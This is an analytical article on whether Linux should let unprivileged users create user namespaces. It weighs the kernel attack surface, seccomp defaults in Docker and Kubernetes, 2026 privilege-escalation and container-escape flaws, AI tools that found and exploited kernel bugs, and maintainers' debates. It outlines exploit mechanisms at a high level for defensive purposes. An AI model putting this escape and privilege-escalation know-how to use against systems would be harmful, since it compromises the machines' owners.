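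The comparison in Edera's *Sysbox Increases Kernel Attack Surface By 267 Percent* is well controlled because all the containers ran the same image on one machine with Ubuntu 24.04 and Linux 6.17. An ordinary Docker container reached nine operations. A Sysbox container reached the same nine and 24 more, an increase of about 267%. It could create every type of namespace that Edera tested, nest user namespaces 32 levels deep, reach nf_tables and perform nine of the ten mount operations.

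Sysbox still blocked seven operations that a privileged container allowed, including loading BPF programs and creating device files. Edera accepts that Sysbox users are better off than those running privileged containers. The count also leaves out the protection a user namespace gives after an escape.

Such counts mean little without knowing whether other workloads share the kernel. In one of Edera's own virtual machines, the program reached all 40 operations, the worst possible score, but no other workload used that kernel.

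### The filter that closes this path

The ordinary Docker container reached only nine operations because Docker applies a seccomp filter, which limits the system calls a process may make. The filter runs before the code that the system call would reach, so it can refuse a request for a new user namespace even when the host allows ordinary users to create one.

Docker applies its default seccomp profile to every container unless the user overrides it. The profile lists the allowed system calls and blocks around 44 of more than 300. It denies `unshare` and any use of `clone` that would create a new namespace. The kernel already requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN to create most namespaces, but it doesn't for user namespaces, so the filter is what stops a container from creating them. Docker's example of becoming root with `unshare` inside a container works only with `seccomp=unconfined`, which turns the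 filter off. Edera reports that the profile makes an exception for containers with CAP_SYS_ADMIN.

The filter can also stop some automatic module loading. Docker's profile now blocks the cryptography sockets used in the Openwall demonstration, so a container's request for one never reaches the code that would load the module.

Kubernetes, by contrast, applies no seccomp profile by default. A pod's configuration can select `RuntimeDefault`, which applies the container runtime's profile, `Localhost`, which applies a profile stored on the machine, or `Unconfined`, which applies none. Kubernetes (2021) explained that `Unconfined` remained the default for compatibility with existing workloads, while acknowledging that more of them would run without a filter as a result. Version 1.22 introduced a way to change the default for a whole machine, but Kubernetes' design document, *KEP-2413*, makes the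 change conditional on a kubelet setting. That setting was still required when the option became generally available, and Kubernetes developers drafted a release note telling administrators to set `seccompDefault` to `true`.

Unless an administrator sets `--seccomp-default` to true, only pods that request the seccomp filter get it. The security company Tenable therefore includes the setting in its audit check *4.2.14 Ensure that the --seccomp-default parameter is set to true*. Even with the setting on, privileged containers run without a filter. The Kubernetes project also warns that default profiles can differ between runtimes and between versions of the same runtime.

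This explains Edera's EKS result. The container could create a user namespace at the start of the test, so no filter was blocking it. The result therefore applies to Kubernetes pods without a seccomp profile on hosts that allow unprivileged user namespaces, but not to ordinary Docker containers. Edera's later test supports this, since a pod with no security settings reached 13 operations and the same pod with `RuntimeDefault` reached nine. If the program again tried each operation without first creating a user namespace, an attacker could probably reach more than those 13.

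Edera advises administrators to check the kernel setting `max_user_namespaces` and claims that any value above zero lets every container on the machine reach nf_tables. Its own Docker result contradicts this. The machine allowed user namespaces, since Sysbox depends on them, but the ordinary Docker container still could not create one.

### Using a user namespace without being able to create one

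In the EKS test, the container created the user namespace itself, which a pod without `hostUsers: false` can also do if it has no seccomp filter. The test therefore doesn't show that giving a pod its own user namespace is dangerous. In the advisory that GitLab reproduces, runc's maintainers recommend user namespaces for all containers. The runtime creates these namespaces before the container's program starts, so the seccomp filter can stay on.

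With both in place, the container keeps its protection against escapes, and its root cannot gain a full set of capabilities by creating a nested namespace. Edera's published tests don't include this combination. Container runtimes normally give the program only a short list of capabilities, without CAP_NET_ADMIN or CAP_SYS_ADMIN. Sysbox, by contrast, deliberately gives the program root's powers within the container's namespace, so the program can reach nf_tables from the start.

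A Kubernetes administrator can restore some of this access to kernel code by granting a pod more capabilities. Kubernetes promotes this as a benefit of user namespaces: a pod with `hostUsers: false` can use CAP_NET_ADMIN to administer its own network but not the host's. But the pod's requests then pass the namespace check and reach the kernel network code it shares with the host. A filter that blocks new user namespaces doesn't prevent this, because the pod doesn't need to create one.

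The filter also blocks legitimate nested sandboxes. A developer who wants to run bubblewrap inside an ordinary Docker container has to loosen the filter, which also lets every other program in that container request a user namespace. The filter covers only processes in the container, so a user logged in to the host, like fred, can still create user namespaces unless the host's settings prevent it.

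## How many kernel flaws have depended on user namespaces?

A large share of recent local privilege escalations, attacks that turn an ordinary account into root, have involved user namespaces. Between half and four-fifths of the kernel exploits that researchers published in 2026 create a user namespace, depending on the collection. Some of the most serious exploits of the year work without one.

These figures are rough because anyone counting has to read the exploits, and which exploits exist depends on where researchers look and what others pay them to find.

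### Edera's list

Edera catalogued kernel CVEs from 2020 to 2025 that involved user namespaces. It speaks of forty, but its breakdown adds up to 42:

| Part of the kernel | CVEs | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Netfilter, including nf_tables | 18 | 43% |
| BPF | 6 | 14% |
| File systems and mounting | 5 | 12% |
| Other networking | 4 | 10% |
| io_uring (an interface for fast input and output) | 3 | 7% |
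| Other | 6 | 14% |

Edera included a flaw if an attacker needed a user namespace to exploit it, or if a namespace made exploitation substantially easier. It later says that every CVE on the list required user namespaces. That would be true only if every flaw met the first condition, and the BPF entries probably don't. An attacker doesn't need a namespace to load a BPF program on a kernel that lets ordinary users load them, and a namespace doesn't help on one that doesn't, like the kernel in Edera's EKS test.

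The three io_uring flaws may also not belong on the list, because a process needs no capability to use io_uring. An exploit might still have created a namespace for some other step. Leaving out both groups would reduce the list to 33.

The case for counting the 18 netfilter flaws is stronger, because an ordinary user normally can't configure nf_tables without creating a user namespace. Edera dates one to 2021, five to 2022, eight to 2023 and four to 2024. It also says that researchers discovered this attack route in about 2021 or 2022, so the rise partly reflects how many people were looking. The fall in 2024 could mean that fewer bugs were left or that people were looking elsewhere.

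The list also leaves out local privilege escalations that didn't involve user namespaces, so it can't show what share of the total did.

### What bounty hunters and contestants used

Google's kCTF bounty programme is a better source for estimating the share that depended on user namespaces, because researchers could use any method that worked. The programme gave them access to a machine on Google's managed Kubernetes service and paid them if they could steal a hidden file, the "flag". Slashdot's *Google's New Bug Bounties Include Their Custom Linux Kernel's Experimental Security Mitigations* quotes Google as saying that every flag taken by 2022 had come from a container escape through a kernel flaw, even though the whole service was in scope.

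*Our learnings from 42 Linux kernel exploits* (Koczka, 2023), posted to a security mailing list, reported that Google's programme had received 42 kernel exploits by June 2023. Google (2023) reported that 60% of the past year's submissions had exploited io_uring, and that it had paid around $1 million for io_uring exploits, out of $1.8 million since the programme began. In response, Google disabled io_uring on ChromeOS and its production servers, and blocked Android apps from using it.

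The test machines allowed unprivileged user namespaces, so researchers could have attacked nf_tables, but 60% of that year's submissions exploited io_uring instead. This is evidence against treating user namespaces as the main way to attack the kernel. Some io_uring exploits may also have used a namespace, so the share that used one could be higher than 40%.

Later bounty data is harder to interpret because Google changed the rewards. Google (2022) announced a bonus for exploits that work without unprivileged user namespaces, because the default seccomp policy denies these namespaces to containers without CAP_SYS_ADMIN. kernelCTF, which took over kernel exploits in June 2023, kept the incentive. Under an early version of its rules, Google added $20,000 to a base reward of $21,337 on one target. On another, it paid $21,000 for an exploit that used neither user namespaces nor io_uring, and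 half that for an exploit that used either. It also planned to disable nf_tables on the first target. Researchers therefore had good reason to look for flaws they could exploit without user namespaces, so a count of kernelCTF entries would probably understate how many flaws a user namespace exposes.

Flaws that require a user namespace and flaws that don't both kept turning up. CVE-2025-38617 is a bug in packet sockets that dates back to 2005. Calif's *A Race Within A Race*, an account of a kernelCTF entry, reports that exploiting it requires CAP_NET_RAW, which an attacker can get through a user namespace. PT SWARM's *Kernel-hack-drill and a new approach to exploiting CVE-2024-50264 in the Linux kernel* reports that an unprivileged user can trigger CVE-2024-50264 without a user namespace. That bug is in the sockets that virtual machines use to talk to their host.

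Figures from Pwn2Own, a contest that pays researchers to break into up-to-date products, suggest a larger role for user namespaces. In May 2024 Biederman questioned whether they were still a notable source of exploits and asked for evidence. Johansen (2024), who works on AppArmor at Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, replied on the kernel mailing list that four of the five hacks at Pwn2Own 2023 had used them. Johansen added that hacks in 2020, 2021 and 2022 had also used them, but could not recall how many.

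Five hacks is a tiny sample, and Johansen's colleagues were by then restricting user namespaces in Ubuntu. Still, the two sets of figures don't contradict each other. A contestant needs only one way in and will take the most convenient, so both sets show what attackers found easiest on machines where user namespaces were available, but not how many attackers would have failed if the feature had been off.

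### Two flaws with reports of real attacks

CVE-2022-0185 was a bug in `fsconfig`, a system call that sets options for a file system before a program mounts it. When handling these options, the kernel could write past the end of a buffer and corrupt other kernel memory. The exploit required CAP_SYS_ADMIN, and an ordinary user had to create a user namespace to get it.

Edera says that attackers used this flaw to escape from real Kubernetes containers, but it doesn't name an incident. The claim is plausible, since Kubernetes pods run without a seccomp filter by default.

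CVE-2024-1086 was a flaw in nf_tables, the kernel's packet filter. The filter gives each packet a verdict, such as accept or drop, and a drop verdict can carry an error code. Patch Day Alert's *The Linux firewall bug your users can reach* explains that the kernel failed to reject positive values for this code. One of them made a dropped packet look like an accepted one. The kernel had already freed the packet's memory, but later code treated the packet as still there and could free the same memory again. Attackers can often use this kind of mistake, called a double free, to take control of the kernel. An ordinary user needed a user namespace to set up a rule that returned this verdict.

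The flaw affected kernels from 3.15 to an early version of 6.8. It became public on 31 January 2024, along with a fix. In March the researcher Notselwyn published an exploit for versions 5.14 to 6.6, and Edera cites a success rate of 99.4%. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. According to Patch Day Alert, CISA added this one on 30 May 2024 and marked it as used in ransomware attacks, and reports of ransomware groups using it continued through 2025.

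Those later victims were presumably running kernels without a fix that had been available for a year or more. Either installing the fix or blocking unprivileged user namespaces would have protected them, but an administrator could have blocked the namespaces before anyone knew about the bug.

### The named flaws of 2026

Researchers named many of the year's kernel flaws, and the table lists the main ones that lead to root. "Yes" means that an ordinary user needs a user namespace to exploit the flaw. A process that already has CAP_NET_ADMIN over its own network usually doesn't need one.

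| Flaw | Made public | Part of the kernel | User namespace needed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) | 29 April | Cryptography sockets | No |
| Dirty Frag (CVE-2026-43284 and CVE-2026-43500) | 7 May | IPsec and RxRPC networking | Only for the IPsec flaw |
| pedit COW (CVE-2026-46331) | June | Traffic control | Yes |
| GhostLock (CVE-2026-43499) | July | Futexes, which programs use for locking | No |
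| OVSwrap (CVE-2026-64531) | 28 July | Open vSwitch, a virtual network switch | Yes |
| ZcopyReaper (CVE-2026-43502) | September | RDS, a little-used network protocol | Apparently not |
| DirtyAH6 (CVE-2026-80844) | September | IPsec | Yes |
| TUNderflow (CVE-2026-81000) | September | TUN virtual network devices | Yes |
| PPPoEject (CVE-2026-68121) | September | PPPoE, used for some broadband connections | Yes |
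| DiagSpill (CVE-2026-74469) | September | Diagnostics for the SCTP protocol | No |
| CVE-2026-80521 | 22 September | AF_UNIX sockets | No |
| ZDI-CAN-33367 | October | Networking | Probably, for the public exploit |
| NFS2ROOT (CVE-2026-99362) | November | NFS file server | No, the attack is remote |

Copy Fail is the clearest case of a kernel flaw that didn't depend on user namespaces. Linux keeps copies of recently read files in the page cache, an area of memory that the whole machine shares. InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag* describes how a 2017 optimisation in the kernel's cryptography code let an ordinary process make a small write to the cached copy of a file it didn't own. If that file is a setuid root program, the attacker can change what the program does and then run it as root. The security company Theori published a 732-byte Python script that did this, unmodified, on Ubuntu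 24.04, Amazon Linux 2023, RHEL 10.1 and SUSE 16.

Mapping container root to an ordinary host ID does not protect against Copy Fail, because the attack works without permission to write to the file. A process in one container can also change a cached file that other containers are using. A week later, *Dirty Frag* (Kim, 2026) described a similar attack that combines two flaws, one of which requires a user namespace.

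Pedit COW also corrupts the page cache, but an attacker reaches it through traffic control, the part of the kernel that shapes and edits network traffic. The kernel should have made a private copy of the data before editing it, but it checked the range before working out exactly where some edits would go, so a write could land outside the copy and in a cached file. The exploit needs both the traffic-control module and unprivileged user namespaces, according to the Russian news report *На диске всё чисто, а root уже взяли* (Antipov, 2026). The exploit's developer reported getting root on RHEL 10 and Debian 13, which allow such namespaces by default. STAR Labs' *When AI Makes 0-Days Feel Like N-Days* (2026) describes an exploit for another traffic-control flaw with the same requirement.

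OVSwrap is a mistake in Open vSwitch that was harmless until a later change made it exploitable. Open vSwitch stores the length of some data in a 16-bit field, which can't hold a number above 65,535. A larger length wraps round to a small one, and the kernel then reads from the wrong place. Gayathri G (2026), in *CVE-2026-64531*, explains that the field had been unsafe for about 13 years, but a separate 32 KiB limit kept the data too short to overflow it. Developers removed that limit in March 2025 because it was causing failures in large cloud systems.

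An attacker can exploit the flaw on a machine that doesn't use Open vSwitch, because a request from inside a new namespace makes the kernel load the module if it is on disk. The published exploit worked on default installations of more than a dozen distributions, including Debian 13, Fedora 44 and Amazon Linux 2023. In early August, Gayathri G knew of no real attacks.

Asim Manizada, the researcher behind OVSwrap, also published DirtyAH6, TUNderflow, PPPoEject and DiagSpill. OpenNET's *Опасные уязвимости в ядре Linux, KVM, Exim, Unbound, Ghostscript и Suricata* (2026) lists a user namespace or CAP_NET_ADMIN as a requirement for the first three but not for DiagSpill. The Hacker News' *Public Exploits Released for Four Linux Kernel Flaws That Enable Local Root* (2026) also reports this requirement for three of the four. One person therefore found four of the five flaws with a plain "yes" in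 the table, which might look quite different if Manizada had spent the summer on another part of the kernel.

GhostLock and CVE-2026-80521 are in code that almost every program uses. Nebula Security's *IonStack part II* (2026) says that exploiting GhostLock requires no special privilege or kernel configuration and that the flaw had been in every major distribution since 2011. Google paid the company $92,337 for an exploit that escaped from a container and succeeded 97% of the time.

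CVE-2026-80521 is a flaw in how the kernel cleans up AF_UNIX sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. The Hacker News' *Exploit Released for Unpatched Ubuntu Linux Flaw Enabling Host-Root Container Escape* (2026) reports that Docker's and Kubernetes's seccomp profiles allow these sockets by default, so a container can reach the flaw even with seccomp filtering on. The security company DepthFirst released an exploit for Ubuntu 26.04 in September, while Ubuntu was still working on its fix.

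It is less clear whether the October flaw depends on user namespaces. ZDI-CAN-33367 was one of six flaws that Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative sent to public mailing lists, some of them before any released kernel had a fix. Like Dirty Frag, it lets a user alter the cached contents of files. Mascellino (2026), in *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public*, reports that the security company Sysdig expects a restriction on user namespaces to block the public exploit. TuxCare reproduced the attack but had not tested whether the restriction blocks it. TuxCare did get root on Ubuntu 26.04, where the default restriction had blocked the pedit COW exploit, so either its test machine was configured differently or the exploit got past the restriction. Only one of the other five flaws was a local privilege escalation in the kernel. It affected VMware's graphics driver, and its details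 weren't public.

OpenSec's *NFS2ROOT (CVE-2026-99362)* (2026) describes a different sort of attack, which doesn't require an account on the machine. It uses a 12-year-old bug in the kernel's file server that gives root to anyone who can connect to the server over the network. The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026) reports that another serious flaw, in the kernel's TCP code, let Anthropic run commands as root on servers that use Multipath TCP.

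### How much would switching the feature off have prevented?

Twelve of the 13 rows are local attacks, and disabling unprivileged user namespaces would have stopped about half of them. Without the feature, an ordinary user could not have carried out pedit COW, OVSwrap, DirtyAH6, TUNderflow or PPPoEject, and the public exploit for ZDI-CAN-33367 would probably have failed too. Dirty Frag would have worked only on machines with the RxRPC module. The other five attacks would have worked as before.

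The share is higher in a larger collection of exploits. In September, the discoverers of ZcopyReaper pointed to public exploits for about 20 kernel flaws from 2026. To find out which ones mattered to systems that don't allow unprivileged namespaces, Orgis (2026), in *Linux kernel LPEs*, searched the 21 exploit folders for `unshare`, a call that creates namespaces. Seventeen contained code to create a user namespace.

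That makes 81%, but a text search can miscount. In two of the 17 folders, the call appears only in a shared helper file, which the exploit may never use to create a namespace. Without those two, the share falls to 15 of 21, or 71%. An exploit may also create a namespace for convenience, even though the same flaw could be exploited without one. The search could also undercount, because it would have missed programs that create a namespace through `clone`. Orgis concluded that unprivileged network namespaces would stay forbidden on the systems in Hamburg, and asked whether anyone could explain the four remaining exploits.

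The gap between a half and four-fifths may partly come from how flaws get names. A flaw that works on any Linux machine gets more attention than one that needs a particular setting, so a list of famous flaws probably overrepresents those that don't need a namespace. Both collections are small enough that a few additions would change the result.

An attacker needs only one working flaw, so these percentages don't translate directly into risk. On a server that nobody updated between April and September, Copy Fail alone would have given any local user root, with or without user namespaces. On a server whose administrator installs every fix within days, each flaw leaves the server exposed only until the update arrives. Switching off user namespaces would have prevented about half of those brief exposures in 2026, or more if the larger collection is a better guide. The administrator would still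 have had to patch Copy Fail and GhostLock quickly.

The benefit of a ban also depends on who runs code on the machine. A container with Docker's default filter can't create a user namespace anyway, so a ban on the host would add little protection against attacks from inside it. A ban matters most on machines where people log in, or where pods or build jobs run without a filter. OVSwrap's discoverer thinks that even with a ban, a container with CAP_NET_ADMIN over its own network could reach the flaw, although the published exploit doesn't demonstrate this.

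Blocking unused kernel modules would have stopped a different but overlapping set of flaws than a ban on user namespaces would. Administrators could stop Copy Fail, Dirty Frag, pedit COW and OVSwrap by preventing the relevant modules from loading, if they knew which ones to block. A ban on user namespaces doesn't stop Copy Fail. Orgis locks module loading entirely once a machine has started, and said this had helped many times, most recently against ZcopyReaper. Neither method would have stopped GhostLock or CVE-2026-80521, because they involve futexes and AF_UNIX sockets, which programs can't do without.

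### AI tools have raised the pace

Theori found Copy Fail with Xint Code, its AI security tool. The company says this took about an hour of scanning the kernel's cryptography code, with one prompt from an operator and no specially written test software. The bug had been in the kernel since 2017. InfoQ suggests that it survived because reviewers of this code concentrate on whether the cryptography is sound and rarely ask whether the kernel should be writing to that memory. Theori reported the flaw on 23 March 2026, and the fix reached the main kernel on 1 April, four weeks before the public announcement.

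AI also helped find GhostLock, OVSwrap and CVE-2026-80521. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic found five kernel flaws with Claude Code by running it over every source file in a simple loop. One was a 23-year-old buffer overflow in the NFS code that an attacker could exploit over the network. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-M3T0RBQ8*, a record of what appears to be the same flaw, the kernel reserved 112 bytes for a reply that could be 1,056 bytes long, so up to 944 bytes spilled into adjacent memory. Kernel maintainers told Carlini that AI reports used to be mostly noise, but that the security lists now received five to ten valid ones a day.

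Different teams now find the same bugs at nearly the same time. When DepthFirst reported CVE-2026-80521 on 5 August, the maintainers replied that a researcher at OpenAI had already reported it independently. DepthFirst had had a working exploit since at least 24 July, when it used one to win a kernelCTF slot. If two companies can find a flaw within weeks of each other, an attacker with similar tools could have found it too.

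AI can also write the exploit, which used to require rare expertise. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) tested whether AI agents could build a working attack from a known flaw and an input that triggered it. The test included 193 cases from the Linux kernel. In these, each agent started in a sandbox inside a virtual machine and had to read a secret that even root in a user namespace couldn't reach. With two hours per case, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 22 kernel cases and Claude Mythos Preview in 12. Their predecessors, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in one each.

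The two kernel settings that Wang and colleagues could switch were access to user namespaces and a defence that randomises where the kernel sits in memory. Across the kernel, browser and application cases combined, turning on the standard defences lowered the AI models' success rates substantially, but not to zero. Those models date from May 2026 or earlier. By November, OpenSec's AI system Antara had built the whole NFS2ROOT exploit, from the memory overflow to a root shell, with no human involved.

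Edera predicted that the next 40 flaws involving user namespaces would take less than five years to appear, and the exploits that Orgis searched suggest that it was right. Edera's 42 CVEs cover six calendar years, an average of seven a year. The 21 folders cover 20 different CVEs, because one appears twice, and 14 to 16 of those have an exploit that creates a user namespace. That is at least double the earlier yearly average, from a single collection in little more than eight months. The comparison is only approximate because the two counts use different criteria.

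A public fix can also reveal a flaw. The patch for pedit COW appeared on a public mailing list in late May as an ordinary data corruption fix, and it was not identified as a security matter for several weeks. The flaw received its CVE number on 16 June, and a working exploit appeared within a day. Administrators who wait for a CVE before acting had almost no time to install the update, while those who had already blocked unprivileged user namespaces were safe from that exploit even before the patch was written.

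## Why have most Linux distributions left user namespaces on?

Debian, Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL), Fedora and Arch Linux let ordinary users create user namespaces by default, although blocking this would have stopped about half of the named local attacks of 2026. They allow it mainly because sandboxes depend on the feature. A browser or container tool that can't create a user namespace has to get root privileges some other way or use a weaker sandbox.

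McVittie (2024), who maintains Debian's bubblewrap package, described the choice in *Linux* as a trade-off between the attack surface of the kernel and that of ordinary programs. If a distribution blocks unprivileged user namespaces, some attacks on the kernel fail, but bubblewrap and Chromium's sandbox must then be setuid root to work, and a bug in either could give any user root access. If the distribution allows the namespaces, these programs need no special privilege, but ordinary users can reach more kernel code, all of which has to be secure.

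### What sandboxes need

bubblewrap starts by creating a private mount namespace with an empty root directory. It then attaches only the host directories that the caller lists. With `--ro-bind /usr /usr`, for example, the sandboxed program can read the host's `/usr` directory but can't change it. bubblewrap gets the privileges for these steps from a user namespace, as the Russian news report *Bubblewrap 0.12* (2026) explains.

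Many desktop users rely on unprivileged user namespaces without knowing it, through the sandboxing tool bubblewrap. According to Debian's *bubblewrap kernel requirements*, Flatpak runs its apps in bubblewrap, and the image library glycin uses it when opening pictures. If someone downloads a malicious image and the file manager makes a thumbnail of it, the sandbox keeps the attack away from the rest of the system. Steam also uses bubblewrap, but only to give some games a predictable set of software libraries.

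Other kernel features can replace only part of what user namespaces do. Obenour (2024), in *Linux*, preferred seccomp combined with Landlock, which lets an ordinary program restrict its own access to files. But she did not think the two could yet do everything browsers need, and she knew of no good alternative for containers.

### Flaws in setuid bubblewrap

Debian 10 and RHEL 7 installed bubblewrap setuid root because their kernels didn't let ordinary users create user namespaces. When bubblewrap builds a sandbox in this mode, an unprivileged part of the program sends requests for operations such as mounts to a part with root privileges. In three known cases, a mistake let the user attach to the program as a debugger would and exploit those privileges.

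Debian first packaged bubblewrap in May 2016 and made it setuid nine days later, according to Debian's *changelog*. The first flaw, CVE-2016-8659, surfaced that October. Ubuntu's *CVE-2016-8659* (2017) explains that bubblewrap had set a flag that could let a local user attach to the process and send commands to its privileged part.

CVE-2020-5291 affected bubblewrap 0.4.0, whose `--userns2` option could leave the process running as root while the user could trace it. NVD's *CVE-2020-5291* notes that the attack required both a setuid bubblewrap and a kernel that allowed unprivileged user namespaces. At the time, Debian's defaults met only the first condition and Ubuntu's met only the second, so neither was exposed by default. But if a Debian administrator turned on unprivileged user namespaces and left bubblewrap setuid, any user could become root.

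The most recent of the three vulnerabilities affected bubblewrap versions 0.11.0 and 0.11.1. McVittie (2026), in *bubblewrap CVE-2026-41163*, reported that a user could take over the unprivileged part of the program and trigger any of the privileged operations, including overlay mounts, which setuid bubblewrap is supposed to refuse. Few systems were vulnerable, because most distributions no longer installed the program setuid. The exceptions included an optional Arch package for users of its hardened kernel, and Gentoo's package when built with a particular option. Gentoo published its security notice, *Bubblewrap* (2026), in August, almost four months after the fix.

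Three flaws in ten years is a much better record than the kernel's, where at least 14 flaws from 2026 alone have a public exploit that creates a user namespace. However, researchers had little reason to examine setuid bubblewrap once the big distributions had dropped it, and bubblewrap is only one of the programs that would need root powers. Some programs, such as Flatpak's version of Chromium, also don't work with setuid mode. The case for user namespaces is therefore stronger on how many programs can have a sandbox than on the number of flaws.

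Bubblewrap can still have bugs when it runs without the setuid bit, but they don't give an attacker root on the host. CVE-2017-5226 let a sandboxed program insert keypresses into the terminal the user had started it from, and so run commands outside the sandbox. The first fix cut the program off from the terminal, which broke interactive shells, so the developers made it optional. Anyone who runs untrusted code in bubblewrap from a terminal therefore needs to add `--new-session` or use seccomp to block the request that inserts keypresses, as Flatpak does. Another flaw, fixed in August 2026, let bubblewrap follow links out of the sandbox during setup and create files or directories in the wrong place.

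Current versions of bubblewrap have no setuid mode. Version 0.11.2, from April 2026, refused to run setuid unless it was built with an option enabled, and 0.12.0 removed that option in August. According to NewReleases' *github containers/bubblewrap v0.12.0*, a copy of the project's release notes, other changes had made the mode hard to support, and basically all modern distributions allow unprivileged user namespaces to some extent. An administrator who blocks these namespaces now cannot use current bubblewrap or Flatpak, which depends on it.

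### The off switch that the kernel's maintainer refused

In January 2016 Kees Cook proposed a kernel setting that would let administrators turn user namespaces off. Most administrators run a kernel that their distribution has built with the feature included, so without such a setting they would have to build their own kernel to disable it. Biederman, who maintained the code, rejected the proposal.

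Biederman (2016), in *[PATCH 0/2] sysctl*, argued that the setting would do nothing for people who had never heard of user namespaces, because it left the feature on by default. He said it would also work poorly in an emergency, because processes already in a user namespace would stay there after an administrator changed the setting. The machine would need a reboot, and many administrators would get that wrong. Cook pointed out that two distributions already had a similar setting and that others probably wanted one. A few days later, Cook (2016), in *[PATCH v2] sysctl*, sent a simpler version, citing continued "unexpected security exposures".

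Biederman's first objection is a complaint about the default, since a switch still helps the few people who use it. His second objection holds for anyone who reacts after a flaw becomes public, but not for administrators who turn user namespaces off in advance.

In March 2016, Andy Lutomirski looked for a restriction that kernel developers could accept. In *Thoughts on tightening up user namespace creation* (Lutomirski, 2016), he doubted that developers would ever fully deal with the attack surface and suggested a list of users and groups allowed to create user namespaces. Another idea was a token that a trusted program would give to applications that needed one. In a discussion on the Linux kernel mailing list that month, Cook called the change in attack surface substantial and repeated the demand for a global switch. One participant proposed a new capability just for creating user namespaces,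 which administrators could give to chosen users and container managers.

Biederman instead wrote limits on how many namespaces of each type a user may create. Cook (2016), in *[PATCH 0/10] userns*, quotes their two purposes: to set a sane upper bound, and to let sandboxes reduce the attack surface of the code inside them. The limits apply separately in each user namespace, so a sandbox can set its own to zero to stop the code inside it from creating more namespaces. An administrator can turn off user namespace creation for the whole machine with `user.max_user_namespaces=0`, but this also applies to root.

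### Debian turns the feature on

Debian had its own switch, `kernel.unprivileged_userns_clone`, that controlled whether ordinary users could create user namespaces. Until Debian 11 came out in 2021, it was off by default, so only root could create them. As McVittie understood it, the code came from patches that the kernel's developers had already rejected, and Debian saw no point in submitting it again.

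In April 2020, Ben Hutchings, one of Debian's kernel maintainers, didn't want to keep patching the kernel forever, so he proposed that Debian allow unprivileged user namespaces by default, deprecate its own switch for them, and tell administrators to use `max_user_namespaces` instead (quoted in McVittie, 2020, *Bug#898446*). One drawback was that nobody could write a standard configuration file to turn the feature back on, because the normal limit depends on the machine's memory.

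Debian enabled unprivileged user namespaces by default with Linux 5.10, and in January 2021 it stopped installing bubblewrap setuid. A draft of the release notes in Debian's *Bug#987777* (2021) said that the feature had been off by default because it exposed more security issues in the kernel, but that the benefits of more widespread sandboxing "probably now outweigh this risk". The published notes also say that browsers and container managers could now build tighter sandboxes without a setuid program.

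A year and a half later, in *Bug#1012547*, a user named Philippe asked Debian to turn unprivileged user namespaces off by default again. The request listed six kernel flaws from 2019 to 2022 that the old default would have blocked, including the file system flaw CVE-2022-0185. Philippe argued that few servers or desktops needed user namespaces, and that a package that did could turn them on or ask the administrator. Philippe wanted the feature to stay off until at least five to ten years had passed without another such flaw.

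In October 2022, someone replying in Debian's bug tracker disputed that user namespaces increase the attack surface overall, arguing that without them people give programs more power, for instance by running a container runtime as root. This is a fair point about machines that run containers, but it doesn't apply to a server that runs neither containers nor sandboxes. Philippe's proposal would have suited such a server. On a desktop, it would have either switched off protection that people use every day or left each package to turn the feature back on for the whole machine. Philippe saw the second danger and asked that packages at least use one common configuration file.

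Debian kept the new default. By April 2024 Philippe was describing the request as "wontfix", Debian's label for requests its developers don't intend to carry out.

The rest of Hutchings's plan went slowly. In November 2022, Taggart noted in *Bug#1024186* that only the default had changed, and proposed removing the switch in Debian 13. Taggart thought that desktops had come to depend on user namespaces, but that turning them off was still worthwhile on machines that didn't need them. Debian's 2026 documentation still describes the switch, which defaults to 1 (allowed), but recommends using the kernel's own limit to turn user namespaces off.

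### Torvalds and Biederman disagree

In October 2022 Paul Moore asked Torvalds to accept a hook for user namespace creation in Linux 6.1. A hook is a point in the kernel where a security module, such as SELinux, can allow or deny an operation. Moore (2022), in *[GIT PULL] LSM patches for v6.1*, acknowledged that Biederman had rejected the hook several times. Moore argued, in a passage quoted in Biederman's reply in the same thread (2022), that distributions wanted finer control and were removing user namespaces from their kernels or disabling them machine-wide because the kernel offered nothing better. The hook would change nothing until an administrator or distribution loaded a rule that used it.

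Torvalds had already merged it. In the same thread, Torvalds (2022) said that letting users create their own namespaces had probably been "a mistake", but that Linux was stuck with it. He estimated, without giving a source, that 99% of code had no use for the feature, and said it had given attackers a large new part of the kernel to attack. He wanted a way to let only trusted applications create namespaces.

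Biederman replied that `max_user_namespaces` already provided some control. Torvalds called it useless for this purpose, because a distribution has to allow a few namespaces for browser sandboxes and an attacker needs only one. Effective control has to depend on which program is creating the namespace. The kernel can't distinguish Chrome from an attacker's program by itself, so it needs outside rules, which security modules provide. Torvalds also saw no reason to exempt user namespaces from security hooks when the kernel already had one for something as ordinary as creating a file.

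Biederman's objections were more practical than Torvalds's replies made them sound. One was that some programs, when denied a user namespace, keep running without one instead of exiting. In Biederman's tests, Chrome appeared to drop its sandbox without telling the user. He considered this a loss of security caused by a rule meant to improve it, and would have preferred the kernel to kill the program so that somebody would notice.

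He also thought the hook was in the wrong place. A user namespace contains very little code of its own, and the bugs are in the file systems and network features it makes reachable. Another developer, Serge Hallyn, had shown that a process could reach the same features with `setns`, a system call for joining an existing namespace. If a user's browser is allowed to create a user namespace, malware running under that user's account may be able to join it. Restricting the creation of namespaces therefore protects less than it appears to, at least on a desktop where some trusted program creates them.

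Oracle's Vegard Nossum had proposed dealing directly with some of the code behind the namespace, and pointed to patches that would restrict kernel module-loading requests from user namespaces (Nossum (2022), in *[GIT PULL] LSM patches for v6.1*). Gorlas put forward a similar idea in 2026.

Biederman estimated that a typical desktop already had a modest chance of containing a kernel bug that could be exploited without user namespaces, and that enabling them raised the chance of an exploitable bug only slightly. Sandboxes, meanwhile, make it harder for an attacker to run code in the first place, and fewer developers will build them if they can't count on user namespaces being available. Biederman accepted that tightly controlled systems should turn off whatever they don't use. For code that is hostile from the start, he thought reasonable safety required a separate machine, or possibly a virtual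 one.

Copy Fail and GhostLock, which needed no user namespace, partly support Biederman's view. But he gave only an impression, without figures, and "slightly" is hard to reconcile with the large share of 2026 exploits that create a user namespace. His view fits best for machines that install updates late, since they are likely to have another vulnerability anyway.

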